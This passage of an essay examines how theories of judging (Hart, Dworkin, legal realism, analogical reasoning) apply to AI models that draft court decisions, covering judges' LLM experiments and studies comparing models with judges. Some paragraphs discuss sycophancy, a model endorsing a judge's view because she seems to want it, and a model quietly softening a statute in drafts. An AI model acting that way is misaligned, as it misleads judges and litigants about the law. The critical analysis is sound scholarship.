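Judges then need a way to tell which principles belong to their law. *Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) approaches this by imagining a novel whose chapters different authors write in turn. One of them receives the opening chapters of *A Christmas Carol* and has to decide whether Scrooge is inherently wicked or a good man corrupted by capitalism. Her reading must fit the earlier chapters. If they describe a kindly young Scrooge, she can't treat him as wicked from birth. If both readings fit, she should choose the one that makes the better novel.

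On Dworkin's account, a judge looks for an interpretation that fits past statutes and decisions and also justifies them, by showing them in their best political light. The requirement of fit limits how far she can follow her own convictions. If the courts have sided with the makers of defective products in a long, unbroken line of cases, she cannot claim to find strong consumer rights there, however much she believes in them. In other areas, several interpretations fit. Dworkin's example is whether a careless driver must compensate relatives who were distressed by watching the accident. Past cases might support a principle that covers all foreseeable distress, or one limited to people who were themselves in physical danger. If the judge finds that both fit well enough, she should pick the one she thinks is more just. Dworkin warned against treating "well enough" as a fixed threshold, because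 a far more attractive interpretation may deserve a more lenient test of fit.

Dworkin held that hard cases have right answers because there is always a further question about which interpretation is best overall, and lawyers' failure to agree on it doesn't show that it has no answer. He imagined a Judge X, who thinks pedestrians should look out for themselves on roads where most drivers speed, and a Judge Y, who thinks pedestrians may assume drivers will obey the limit. The two will read the same accident cases differently, but they can't both be right, because both are trying to say what the law already is.

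Hart replied that this only postpones the judge's choice. Competing principles can support competing analogies, and unless the law also ranks those principles, the judge must rely on her own sense of what is best. His reply seems strong as a description of what judges experience. Dworkin's view better explains what the parties are arguing about, since a landlord's lawyer argues that the tenant already had a duty when she acted, not that the court should create one and apply it retroactively. Both men accept that a judge's moral views play a part in hard cases, but Hart thinks she uses them to add to the law, while Dworkin thinks they help her find what the law already is.

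On Dworkin's view, a drafting model needs a moral theory of the legal system in which it works. General decency is not enough, because the theory has to explain why this country's statutes and precedents are worth following and what they commit its courts to. Dworkin imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could justify a whole legal system at once, and conceded that real judges manage only the part that seems relevant. A language model may resemble Hercules in that it can process far more case law than any judge, which should help it find interpretations that fit past decisions. But even a model that had processed every accident case would need another source for its view of what pedestrians owe to themselves on a fast road.

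Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, the training method built on written principles. Both work from stated values, but Dworkin's judge draws her principles from one community's legal history, whereas a developer writes principles for users in many countries. Today, Judge X and Judge Y disagree in public, and an appeal court can compare their reasons. If both rely on the same model, and it leans towards X's view, the accident cases will look more settled than they are.

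### The realists' suspicion

According to Dajović, Hart called the belief that judges never make law a noble dream and the belief that they always do a nightmare. He considered both illusions and took a position between them. The second belief owed much to the legal realists, a loose group of American lawyers of the 1930s who doubted that the rules in judgments explained the results. In the extreme version that Hart attacked, rules matter only because they help predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings". A more modest version is that a judge may reach her decision by a hunch and then choose a rule to fit it.

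Hart rejected the extreme version because, without rules that give certain people the power to decide, nobody could tell a court from a private citizen with opinions. He answered the modest version by arguing that a decision can be intuitive and still follow a rule. A chess player moves her bishop without thinking about the rules, but would cite them if someone challenged the move. Hart admitted that some judges may only pretend to follow rules, but thought it evident that most really follow them. He offered no measurements to support this claim about behavior, and the proportion could easily differ between boundary disputes and evictions.

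If the legal realists are right even some of the time, a model trained on published opinions learns how judges justify their decisions, not why they make them. Suppose a tribunal's judges tend to extend time for tenants who strike them as honest, then write that the delay was short. A model trained on those opinions will associate extensions with short delays. It will draft an extension for a tenant with a short delay whom the judges would have disbelieved, and a refusal for an honest tenant whose delay was somewhat longer. The drafts will sound just like the tribunal's own, and training on more of the tribunal's opinions won't help, because the real reason isn't in them.

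A developer could try to capture more of what causes judges' decisions by training a model on complete case files and outcomes. But those causes may include prejudice or a bad mood, which no court wants a machine to reproduce. Published reasons have the advantage that judges are prepared to defend them before an appeal court. A model that followed those reasons more strictly than the judges did might be fairer to tenants whom nobody liked, but it would also change the tribunal's practice while appearing to continue it.

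Nobody can overturn the highest court, and some realists took this as support for the view that the law is whatever its judges say. Hart answered by comparing the court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer still has a rule to apply and can apply it badly. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A model that predicts how judges will rule treats law as a game of scorer's discretion. Its predictions can be very useful to a lawyer advising a client, but they are less useful to the highest court, whose judges can't learn what the law requires from a forecast of their own votes.

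### Agreement on cases without agreement on theory

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, described how judges can decide cases while these questions stay open. Caputo presents it as a positivist account of law as reasoning by analogy. The judge starts from a decided case whose result she and her colleagues accept. She notes what it has in common with the new case, looks for a fairly specific principle that explains the old result, and asks whether that principle covers the new facts. Her colleagues need not share her view of why the principle is sound. Sunstein called the outcome an incompletely theorized agreement.

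Three judges might agree that a tenant who was in hospital should have one more day to appeal. The first thinks so because the tenant was not to blame, the second because her home is at stake, and the third because the landlord lost nothing by waiting. When the next tenant is a day late because a court clerk gave her the wrong date, they can agree again without discussing their reasons. They may disagree about a third tenant, who was also late through no fault of her own but whose landlord has already let the flat to somebody else. The first judge's reason still favours an extension, but the third judge's no longer does.

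This is the least demanding of the theories for a drafting model. The model has to find accepted cases, set out the similarities and differences, and propose a modest principle, but it doesn't need a moral theory of the whole legal system. The judge can also check its work by reading the earlier case. It is still difficult to know which similarities matter. In Hart's chapter, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether he must use the same hand, or put the hat under the seat. He copes because he knows roughly what adults care about on such occasions. A model might match two late appeals because both tenants were in hospital, even though the earlier court extended time only because the landlord had agreed.

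### The late appeal again

In the original case, the tenant filed on day 15, and the statute says a late appeal "shall be dismissed" and gives no power to extend time. Hart would probably have placed this in the core, since a harsh result doesn't make the words uncertain. He also noted that the content of some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, matters less than whether everybody can tell what it is, and a time limit looks like one of these rules. Asking about the rule's purpose, as Fuller did, favors the tenant. If the limit exists to prevent needless delay, a delay caused by a hospital stay may fall outside it, as the memorial truck may fall outside the ban on vehicles.

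A draft that followed Dworkin would have to treat "shall be dismissed" as a fact of legal history that limits how far the judge can act on her convictions. But Dworkin's discussion of *Riggs* shows that he did not think a statute's literal wording always decides the case. The draft would therefore depend on whether the courts of this system recognise a principle against penalising people for what they could not help, and whether that principle has ever prevailed over a deadline. If it has not, the model should draft a dismissal. A judge working by analogy would look for the same decisions, but would stop once she had found one close enough to follow.

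A legal realist who looked at what happens to tenants who were in hospital might find that judges rarely dismiss their appeals, and that the decisions in their favour all hold that the 14 days began when the letter arrived. The written deadline remains as strict as ever. A model trained on those decisions would learn to count from the letter's arrival, and would draft a dismissal for a tenant who had been in hospital but was handed her letter on the day the tribunal signed it.

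In the variant, all the theories allow the judge to consider the hospital stay, but they differ over what would count as a mistake. Suppose two judges receive identical facts, and one extends time while the other refuses, both with careful reasons. On Hart's account, both may have decided lawfully, so a supplier testing a model should accept either draft. On Dworkin's account, at least one judge is wrong about the law, and the supplier would have to defend a view of what justice requires between landlords and tenants in order to mark that draft as an error. Sunstein's approach suggests testing the model only on cases whose results judges already accept, such as the patient who was a day late and the tenant who waited three years for no reason. A supplier could build that test, but it would reveal little about the appeals in between, where judges are most likely to want help.

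## The enacted law as the target

A supplier that doesn't want to defend its own view of justice between landlords and tenants can instead build the model to serve the law as enacted. The argument for doing so starts from where judges get their power.

### The argument from legal authority

If the judge dismisses the late appeal, the tenant has to leave her home. The argument's first premise is that the judge's power to do this comes from laws other people made. A constitution or statute set up the court, and the eviction statute governs how it handles late appeals. The second premise is that an assistant has no more authority than the judge it assists. If the judge may not save the appeal out of sympathy for the tenant, she can't gain that right by having a model draft the decision. The draft should therefore follow the same laws that bind her.

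The first premise is largely right, but not all of the "other people" are legislators. Judges made much of the law of negligence in earlier cases, and legislatures leave some choices to courts by granting them discretion. Hart and Dworkin agreed that it is the judge's job to make such choices, but disagreed about what she is doing when she makes them.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes an appeal in a Texas election case. The trial judge had told a newspaper that he used AI to supplement his work on an election-law case, possibly the same one. Judge Edith Jones, writing for the appeals court, quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

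A model arguably has less authority than the judge, since nobody appointed it. A statute that gives the judge a choice doesn't give it to her software, so a model that serves the law should set out the considerations and let her weigh them. The model may still comment on the law, as a clerk may. A clerk with no power to change the 14-day limit may tell the judge that it seems harsh, or that another section might help, but may not write that opinion into the draft as if it were the law.

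The conclusion still doesn't quite follow. A lawyer could accept both premises and say that the model should do whatever the judge asks, because the appeal court will correct the judge if she breaks the law. Supporters justify building the law into the model as well by appealing to equality, predictability and democratic control.

Federal judges in the United States calculate a recommended sentence from guidelines that add "levels" for aggravating facts, and more levels mean more time in prison. Courts disagreed about what two provisions meant, so they could add anything from five to eight levels for essentially the same conduct when a robber pointed a gun at a victim, according to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025). If every court used a model that applied a single reading, this source of inequality would shrink, but any error in that reading would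 affect every court.

Predictability matters most to people who want to stay out of court. Kieffaber (2026), a lawyer with a financial interest in a company that sells AI arbitration, takes this argument furthest. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein explain that he treats predictability as the only goal of textualism, the school that interprets a law by the meaning of its words. He imagines a "Judge.AI" that decides cases and tells citizens in advance what the law allows, and he assumes it is neutral and reads words with perfect accuracy. Such a machine looks attractive, but existing models don't meet that assumption, as the Colombian Constitutional Court found when ChatGPT's answer to the same question changed from one year to the next.

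The argument from democratic control seems the strongest. Voters can remove legislators who pass a harsh deadline, but they have no say in how a company trains its model. If courts apply the deadline as written, tenants and their lawyers will complain, and the legislature can change it. If a model quietly softened the deadline in every draft, the statute would stay harsh on paper and legislators would have little reason to revisit it. However, a legislature may ignore evicted tenants for years, and the argument does nothing to help those who lose their homes in the meantime.

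### Three readings of "physically restrained"

An instruction to serve the law doesn't specify how a model should interpret it. For example, one of the two provisions behind the unequal gun sentences adds two levels to a robber's score if somebody was "physically restrained" to help the robber commit the offence or escape. Whether the increase applies can depend on the interpretation of that phrase.

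Joseph Deleon went into a convenience store and asked for cigarettes. When the cashier opened the register, Deleon pointed a gun at him and took the cash and $40 worth of postage stamps. He left after about a minute, and nothing in the record indicated he had touched the cashier. The trial judge added the two levels. Deleon appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Rosenbaum (2024) wrote both the court's opinion in *United States v. Deleon* and a separate one explaining what she would have done if she had been free to choose.

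Her separate opinion is textualist. She looked up both words in dictionaries and concluded that the restraint has to concern the body. A cashier who stands still because he is terrified is restrained only psychologically, and if that were enough, the word "physically" would add nothing. The official commentary's examples, being "tied, bound, or locked up", are all physical. On this reading, Deleon should not have received the two levels.

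A purposive reader asks what the provision is meant to achieve. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, had pointed out that the two-level increase was meant for a special circumstance, and that it would apply to almost every robbery of an occupied building if pointing a gun were enough. But purpose can also support the opposite result. If the aim is to punish robbers who stop their victims from escaping, a gun may hold a victim as well as a rope does. The Fourth Circuit upheld the increase for a robber who had used a gun to force bank tellers to the floor, because they could neither leave nor thwart the robbery.

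A precedent-based reading starts from what courts have already decided. In 1994 the Eleventh Circuit held that a robber physically restrains his victims if he leaves them "no alternative but compliance", and it repeated this in 2013 and 2023. Under its rules, three-judge panels must follow earlier panels, even ones that overlooked an argument, until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules them. The cashier Deleon robbed had no realistic alternative, so the court upheld the sentence, although all three judges thought the precedents were wrong.

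A model that served only the enacted text would have drafted a decision in Deleon's favour that the panel could not lawfully have signed. The target therefore has to include the precedents that bind the particular court and the rules about when they stop binding it. The law then settles much of the choice between methods, but not all of it. Rosenbaum counted at least five federal appeals courts that read the provision narrowly and four besides her own that read it broadly, while another weighed five factors. A court without a precedent of its own would have had to pick a method, and so would a model drafting for it.

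The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, then changed the text. Its amendment limits the two levels to cases of physical contact or confinement, and the Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* describes the amendment as a response to the conflict between courts. A second change, in the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2025), counts pointing a gun at a specific victim under the separate provision on firearms. Supporters of the enacted law can fairly cite this as an example of how the system should work, because the judges followed a reading they disliked and said so in public, and the Commission rewrote the text. The new text took effect in November 2025, nearly 14 months after Deleon lost his appeal.

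### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

Judge Kevin Newsom, who sat on Deleon's panel, had already become known for consulting ChatGPT about the word "landscaping". In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had turned a family's above-ground trampoline into a ground-level one by digging a pit, building retaining walls and putting a wooden cap on top of them. A girl later fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy didn't define, and the insurer refused to defend him.

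Newsom is a textualist, so he began with dictionaries, but he couldn't derive a single test of what counts as landscaping from them. Requiring something natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring an improvement in appearance would exclude the regrading he had once done in his own yard for practical reasons. Photographs of the trampoline made him feel that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain why and didn't want to decide a case on a feeling. So, half in jest, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT.

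ChatGPT defined landscaping as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and mentioned paths and fences. When asked about an in-ground trampoline, it replied that installing one can be part of landscaping. Google's Bard answered that this depended on the definition and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

Snell lost anyway because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not build or erect recreational equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so the court never had to decide what "landscaping" meant. Newsom agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion about his experiment. Kieffaber, his former clerk, compares its effect on lawyers to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

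Newsom (2024) proposed that judges consider using models alongside dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. His main reason was that textualists want to know how ordinary people use words, and developers train models on hundreds of billions of words that people have written. He also argued that a judge who publishes her questions to a model and its full replies is more open than one who quotes a dictionary without explaining why she chose it. He rejected the idea that judges should mechanically apply a model's definition.

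Newsom acknowledged that people with poor internet access contribute less to the training data, and that a model can miss regional usage. In parts of the American South a "toboggan" can be a stocking cap, but ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. He also came to think he should have asked only what "landscaping" ordinarily means. A model can report how people use a word, as a dictionary does, but he thought it should not apply that meaning to the facts of a case.

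In *Deleon*, Newsom therefore asked only for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". As far as he knew, no reputable dictionary defined the whole phrase. Judges usually define each word and join the definitions together, which works here but would fail for a phrase like "white noise". When he asked Claude twice, the answers differed slightly, which worried him enough to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. His concurrence reports that the 30 answers varied in wording but consistently described bodily force or some device or barrier. He found the variation reassuring, because ordinary people would also give slightly different definitions with a common core.

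Newsom's 30 answers came from three models, so they are less independent than answers from 30 people in the street, who each learned English separately. Repeating a question shows how stable a model's answer is, but not how many people use the phrase that way. Several of the definitions included confining someone to a space, and one of Claude's included blocking a person's path. A judge who accepted all 30 would still have to decide the hardest part of the case, which is whether a man who points a gun across a shop counter is confining the cashier.

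### Can a model measure ordinary meaning?

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a model in this way has to close two gaps. The first is reliability, which means getting the same result when irrelevant details change. The second, which they call epistemic, is whether the method measures what it is supposed to. They imagine a survey that asks cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. A large enough sample could make the results perfectly repeatable, but they would still be useless to an astronomer.

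To test reliability, Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined contract cases from work by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, which they considered the most careful in the field. In one case, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. Arbel and Hoffman had asked an OpenAI model which petition counts if the first is withdrawn and a new one is filed a few years later. The model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that results across the case studies could depend on the choice of model, the prompting strategy or details of the set-up, sometimes enough to change who would win.

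Even a stable 94.72% would be only the probability that the model continues a sentence with a particular word. Nobody has shown that this probability matches the share of English speakers who would read the agreement that way, and Arbel and Hoffman themselves warn against taking such probabilities literally.

Constitutions are harder still, because their texts are old, difficult to amend and full of broad phrases. Coan and Surden (2025) found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. They concluded that judges who use a model must still exercise judgment, because someone has to decide how to word the question and whether to raise objections to the model's answer.

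This sensitivity would let other aims influence a system that officially serves the law. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer whose proposals Grimmelmann and colleagues discuss, has suggested that AI could decide veterans' claims by applying the official benefits manual. If people worried that the AI was too strict, officials could adjust the prompts until a satisfactory percentage of veterans succeeded. The manual would stay the same, but whoever adjusted the prompts would decide how generously it was applied.

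Newsom replies to such criticism that the alternatives have the same faults. Lawyers and judges can shop for a convenient dictionary definition as easily as for a convenient prompt, and dictionary editors also use their judgment about what to include. Surveying the public on each disputed word would be better in principle but is highly impractical. He recommends trying several prompts and several models and disclosing all the results. If a court follows this advice, the other side can at least see when an answer depends on the wording of the prompt. The advice helps more with reliability than with the epistemic gap, because several models can share a mistake.

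An experiment that Hoffman describes in *Contract MadLibs* goes further towards closing that gap, because its questions have known answers. The researchers took real contracts, hid a term in each, and asked readers to choose the original from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Members of the public were right about 50% of the time, and law students and practising lawyers did somewhat better. Language models given only the rest of the contract were right nearly 90% of the time. The researchers propose that courts treat such predictions as ordinary evidence, which the other party can contest.

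This is the defenders' best reply, since the models predicted something real much better than lawyers did, and it is a reason not to dismiss models as mere producers of fluent text. But recovering a missing term is a different task from deciding what a visible term covers, such as "landscaping" in Snell's policy. Contracts also repeat each other a good deal, so a model may do well by predicting what parties usually agree to, while a lawsuit may be about a party who wanted something unusual. With statutes, the legislature's words may also be a compromise that no typical document resembles.

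A court could sensibly have the model list the plausible readings of a disputed phrase, with the prompts attached, and identify the one that binding precedent requires. In *Deleon*, the output would have included the narrow definition and shown that precedent prevented the judges from using it.

### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

A model could read the law correctly and still be a poor judge if good judging sometimes means departing from the rule. A formalist decides by the stated legal rule and ignores sympathy and any facts the rule leaves out. Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran suggest that recent models are more formalist than judges.

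The first repeated an earlier study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), which gave 31 American federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The appeal came from one of two defendants, one portrayed more sympathetically than the other, and precedent either supported the lower court's decision or did not. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions. Law professors predicted in a survey that precedent would have the bigger effect.

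In an experiment, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendants' characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that 91 students at elite American law schools, given the same case, followed the precedent and not their sympathies.

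Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it behaved like the students. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked. In his 2026 lecture, Posner attributed this to models learning only the "official story" of law in published opinions, which is also the explanation that the legal realists' suspicion suggests. Spamann and Klöhn's results fit this explanation well.

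The study of judges had only about eight participants for each version of the case. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law. The effect of sympathy is harder to excuse, because the researchers chose legally irrelevant characteristics. A defendant who lost because the judge found him unpleasant would not have learned this from the written reasons, and would have had trouble raising it on appeal.

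### GPT-5 and a car accident

In the second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a question of choice of law, the rules that decide which state's law governs a dispute with links to several states. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

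The judges' answers came from Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, who had given them realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide the case. A driver had given a friend a lift, and the friend was injured in a crash, as Lawtee recounts in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The judges had to decide whether the law of Kansas or of Nebraska applied. The experiment varied three things:

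- **The accident** happened in either Kansas or Nebraska.
- **The court** sat in either Wyoming, which has a rule for choosing the law, or South Dakota, which has a standard.
- **Sympathy** for the parties was higher or lower.

Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, so a judge may also consider factors such as where the parties live and where their relationship is centred.

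Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges, whereas the war crimes study did. The judges' score of 52% is close to chance, since they had only two states to choose from. That is alarming, even if the conditions were unfavourable. A federal judge ordinarily has clerks to research such a technical question and seldom has to settle it in under an hour.

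The meaning of the score depends on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Posner and Saran adopted Klerman and Spamann's definition, under which any departure from the law counts as an error. This is easy to apply in Wyoming, where a judge who applied Nebraska law to a crash in Kansas was wrong. For South Dakota, the researchers had to decide in advance which state a straightforward reading of the standard favours. A judge who disagreed might have misunderstood the standard or weighed the connections differently, as the standard allows. Posner and Saran acknowledge that such departures may not be lawless at all.

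The 52% figure therefore mixes mistakes, probably plenty of them, with what may have been lawful disagreement. If discretion explained most of the departures, the judges should have done much better in Wyoming, where they had little discretion, but their advantage there was not statistically significant. Each of the eight versions had only seven or eight judges, though, which is too few to rule out a real difference.

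GPT-5's perfect score also means something different in each state. In Wyoming, the model applied a rule correctly every time, which is what most people would want from it, and a supplier could reasonably advertise that result as accuracy. In South Dakota, the model always chose the answer that the researchers had marked as correct, so calling that result accurate depends on accepting their reading of a standard. A stricter test there would also check whether the model recognised that there was something to weigh.

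### Formalism as a virtue and as a fault

Posner and Saran present the choice between formalism and judgment as an old dispute in legal philosophy that a better model can't settle, and they don't conclude that models should replace judges. In *Judge AI* they also argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome on moral, social or policy grounds. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage and another that amused her. In the second, Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals because it decided much as the students did, and few people think students are better judges than professionals.

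The comparison with students is less persuasive than it sounds. We have good reasons not to appoint students as judges, such as their lack of experience with witnesses and trials, but these don't show that the students were wrong to disregard a defendant's appealing personality.

The argument about bad outcomes is more serious, but the war crimes experiment gives it little support. The judges there treated a more likeable defendant differently and wrote about something else. They didn't identify a harsh rule and explain why they were softening it. The court in *Riggs*, however, stated the principle that kept a murderer from inheriting, so later courts could examine it and decide how broadly it applied. Open departures like this may well make the law better, but neither experiment tested how well judges or models handle them.

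In his lecture, covered by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner gave another reason for keeping human judges. If a case is so close that it could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". This fits the argument from legal authority, because if the only reason to follow an assistant is that it states the law correctly, that reason doesn't apply when the law doesn't settle the case.

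The late appeal shows where formalism helps and where it can go wrong. In the original case, a model that quietly worked around "shall be dismissed" because the tenant had been in hospital would mislead the judge about the law. In the variant, where the court may extend time, a model that had learned to ignore anything sad about a litigant would make a legal mistake. GPT-5's results in South Dakota don't show whether it would avoid that mistake, because a list of connections to Kansas and Nebraska is much easier to work through than a question about justice.

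Even in the original case, a strict draft can be useful to a judge who hates the result. It shows her plainly that the statute requires dismissal regardless of the hospital stay. If she still wants the appeal to go ahead, she has to find a legal ground and write it down, where the landlord can read it and challenge it in a higher court.

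## The judge as the target

A judge who hates the strict result in the late appeal may ask her assistant to find a legal ground for avoiding it. A good human clerk would search the statute and earlier decisions, tell the judge if the search found nothing, and then draft whatever the judge decided. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, mentions a representative survey in which Portuguese judges were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks.

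### Why an assistant might serve the judge

The law gives the power to decide the late appeal to a particular judge, who swore an oath. When she and her assistant disagree about what the statute requires, one view has to prevail, and only hers has legal force. An assistant that tried to follow the correct law regardless of her view would in practice follow its own reading, and readings can differ even among judges. Federal appeals courts, for example, disagreed about the meaning of "physically restrained".

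The judge is also responsible for the decision. Solovey and colleagues held focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One participant said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name", so they have to check all of it. According to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the interim guidance for American federal courts also reminds judges that they are accountable for any work they do with AI. It is hard to hold a judge responsible for a draft written to serve an aim that somebody else chose and that she cannot see.

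The tenant can also appeal if the judge makes a mistake, and a higher court will read the judge's reasons, but nobody can appeal against a developer's training decisions. If a model leaned slightly towards landlords, the pattern might be visible only across thousands of decisions, and no single tenant could prove it.

These arguments support leaving the decision to the judge, but not helping her with everything she might want, because she holds her power on conditions. Defenders of the clerk model can accept this limit, since a clerk serves the judge in her official role. A clerk will help write an opinion he disagrees with, but he won't help the judge punish an old enemy. Appeal is also a limited safeguard. A tenant who has just lost her home may be unable to pay for an appeal, and appeal courts defer to trial judges on facts and discretion, where a compliant assistant could do the most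 harm.

### What a clerk does and refuses to do

Clerks' work varies a good deal between courts. At the UK Supreme Court, an assistant may research the law, analyse cases or prepare a chronology, but one judge who spoke to Solovey and colleagues described then reading the cases and documents personally and writing every word of the judgment. US Supreme Court justices rely more on their clerks for drafting. Solovey and colleagues suggest that help with drafting makes more sense in trial courts, which have many more cases. But trial judges must also establish the facts, and a participant who mostly does fact-finding placed it "very much on the human side of the boundary".

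Models can already do some of what clerks do. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, gives an AI tool the court filings and immediately gets a timeline of the case, which used to take his clerks up to an hour to prepare (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*).

Clerks also work under limits set partly by codes of conduct and partly by custom. They keep the court's secrets, stay within the evidence, withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, and tell the judge when they think she is wrong. A court can reproduce some of these limits in a model more easily than others.

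Confidentiality depends mostly on where the court runs the model and what the supplier may keep, so a contract and a secure server can largely protect it. It is harder to keep a model to the evidence in the case. If a clerk visited the shop to see how slippery the floor was, she would be collecting evidence that neither side had a chance to contest. A model that can search the web could do something similar in seconds, and even an offline model may produce a plausible "fact" about the shop from its training. It helps if the developer instructs the model to use only the documents it is given, but the judge still has to check that it followed the instruction.

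A clerk whose brother works for one of the parties can step aside. A model can also pose a conflict of interest, because its developer may be a party to the case. A court hearing a lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, ought not to have ChatGPT summarise the evidence. Some court products run on another company's model, so the court would have to know which model a product uses before it could spot the conflict.

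Candour is probably the hardest quality to reproduce. When a clerk says an argument doesn't work, the judge pays attention because the clerk doesn't say this about every argument. A model can produce objections to any ruling on request. To be as useful as the clerk's, its objections would have to be stronger for weaker rulings, and it would have to raise them without being asked.

Judges who all use the same model also lose the variety that clerks provide. A judge may hire clerks with different views and replace them every year or two, and other judges have clerks of their own.

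### Reasons written after the decision

A clerk often drafts reasons for a decision that the judge has already made. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found a language model used in the same way in Shenzhen, where judges handled hundreds of cases each last year. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li say this is arguably the first time a court has systematically used a language model to generate opinions. They expect this arrangement to last however good the technology becomes, because judges rather than machines are ultimately accountable.

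Judges elsewhere do the same. Rodriguez sometimes decides a case in an area of law he knows well and then has AI draft the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted the Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT because he had decided the case before using it.

If the judge is the alignment target, this order looks ideal, since the model carries out her choice. But Liu and Li, drawing on behavioural research, argue that it may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Suppose a judge leans slightly towards refusing the tenant's extra day, asks the model for reasons to refuse, and receives three good paragraphs. She will probably feel surer, although she has learned nothing new about the case and the model could have written equally good ones in favour of the tenant.

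Liu and Li tested their idea in an experiment with real judges and say it gave "mixed evidence". A profile of Liu in the HKU Bulletin (2025) reports that a line of his research found language models may reinforce judicial bias. That is a reasonable worry, but the experiment alone doesn't show that they do.

The deeper objection, which also supports Quebec's approach, is that when a model writes the reasons for a decision the judge has already chosen, writing them no longer tests the decision. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". For example, a judge may plan to refuse the extension because the delay harmed the landlord. When she starts that paragraph, she looks in the file for the harm, can't find any, and may change her mind. A model asked to justify the refusal could instead write that landlords need to know when a dispute is over. This is true and fills the paragraph,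 so the judge may never notice that the delay didn't harm this landlord.

One participant in the British focus groups similarly said that a critical part of writing "the clever bit of a judgement" is thinking the result through in a human way. Another thought that judges need to recognise when logic is taking them towards a result that looks wrong. A judge can do that while reading a draft, but she misses the points where she might have got stuck writing it herself.

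Defenders can reply that many judges gave up this check long ago, when they began having clerks write their drafts. But a clerk who gets stuck can go back to the judge and explain why. A developer could try to build this into a model by having it identify the weakest step in the reasoning before it returns a draft, or refuse to cover a missing fact with a general statement. A court could test how well the model does this by giving it files with a necessary fact removed.

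Another reply is that writing was never a very effective check. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, judges had to give reasons, but sympathy still influenced their decisions. Giving reasons may still have corrected other mistakes. The experiment couldn't detect this because it compared only the judges' final decisions, not their first impressions.

The most practical reply is that a judge can use the model to create a new check, by asking for the best draft in each direction and comparing what each relies on. If the draft granting the extension cites the hospital records and the draft refusing it cites only the general value of deadlines, she has a reason to reconsider. Rodriguez does something like this when he asks AI to find weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument or suggest questions for a lawyer before a hearing. But reading two drafts takes longer than reading one, and a busy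 judge may skip the comparison in cases that seem easy.

### Models that agree with the judge

A model that writes reasons for a judge's decision at her request is following instructions. A different problem, which researchers call sycophancy, arises if she asks whether her decision is right and the model says yes because she appears to want that answer. Training can encourage sycophancy because people who rate a model's answers may prefer those that agree with them.

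The evidence from legal work is limited and mixed. ChatGPT supported the Cartagena judge's ruling, but the ruling was sound, so the agreement doesn't prove sycophancy. Coan and Surden found that models were sensitive to counterarguments, which suggests that a judge who pushes back could often get the answer she prefers. But GPT-4o kept following the precedent in the war crimes appeal whichever prompt Posner and Saran tried.

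A judge can reduce the risk by not revealing her view. If she asks "May the court extend time here?" before saying which way she leans, the answer can't simply repeat her opinion. But a rule that she must decide first and use the model only for drafting removes this option, because an instruction to draft a refusal reveals her view.

### When the judge follows the model

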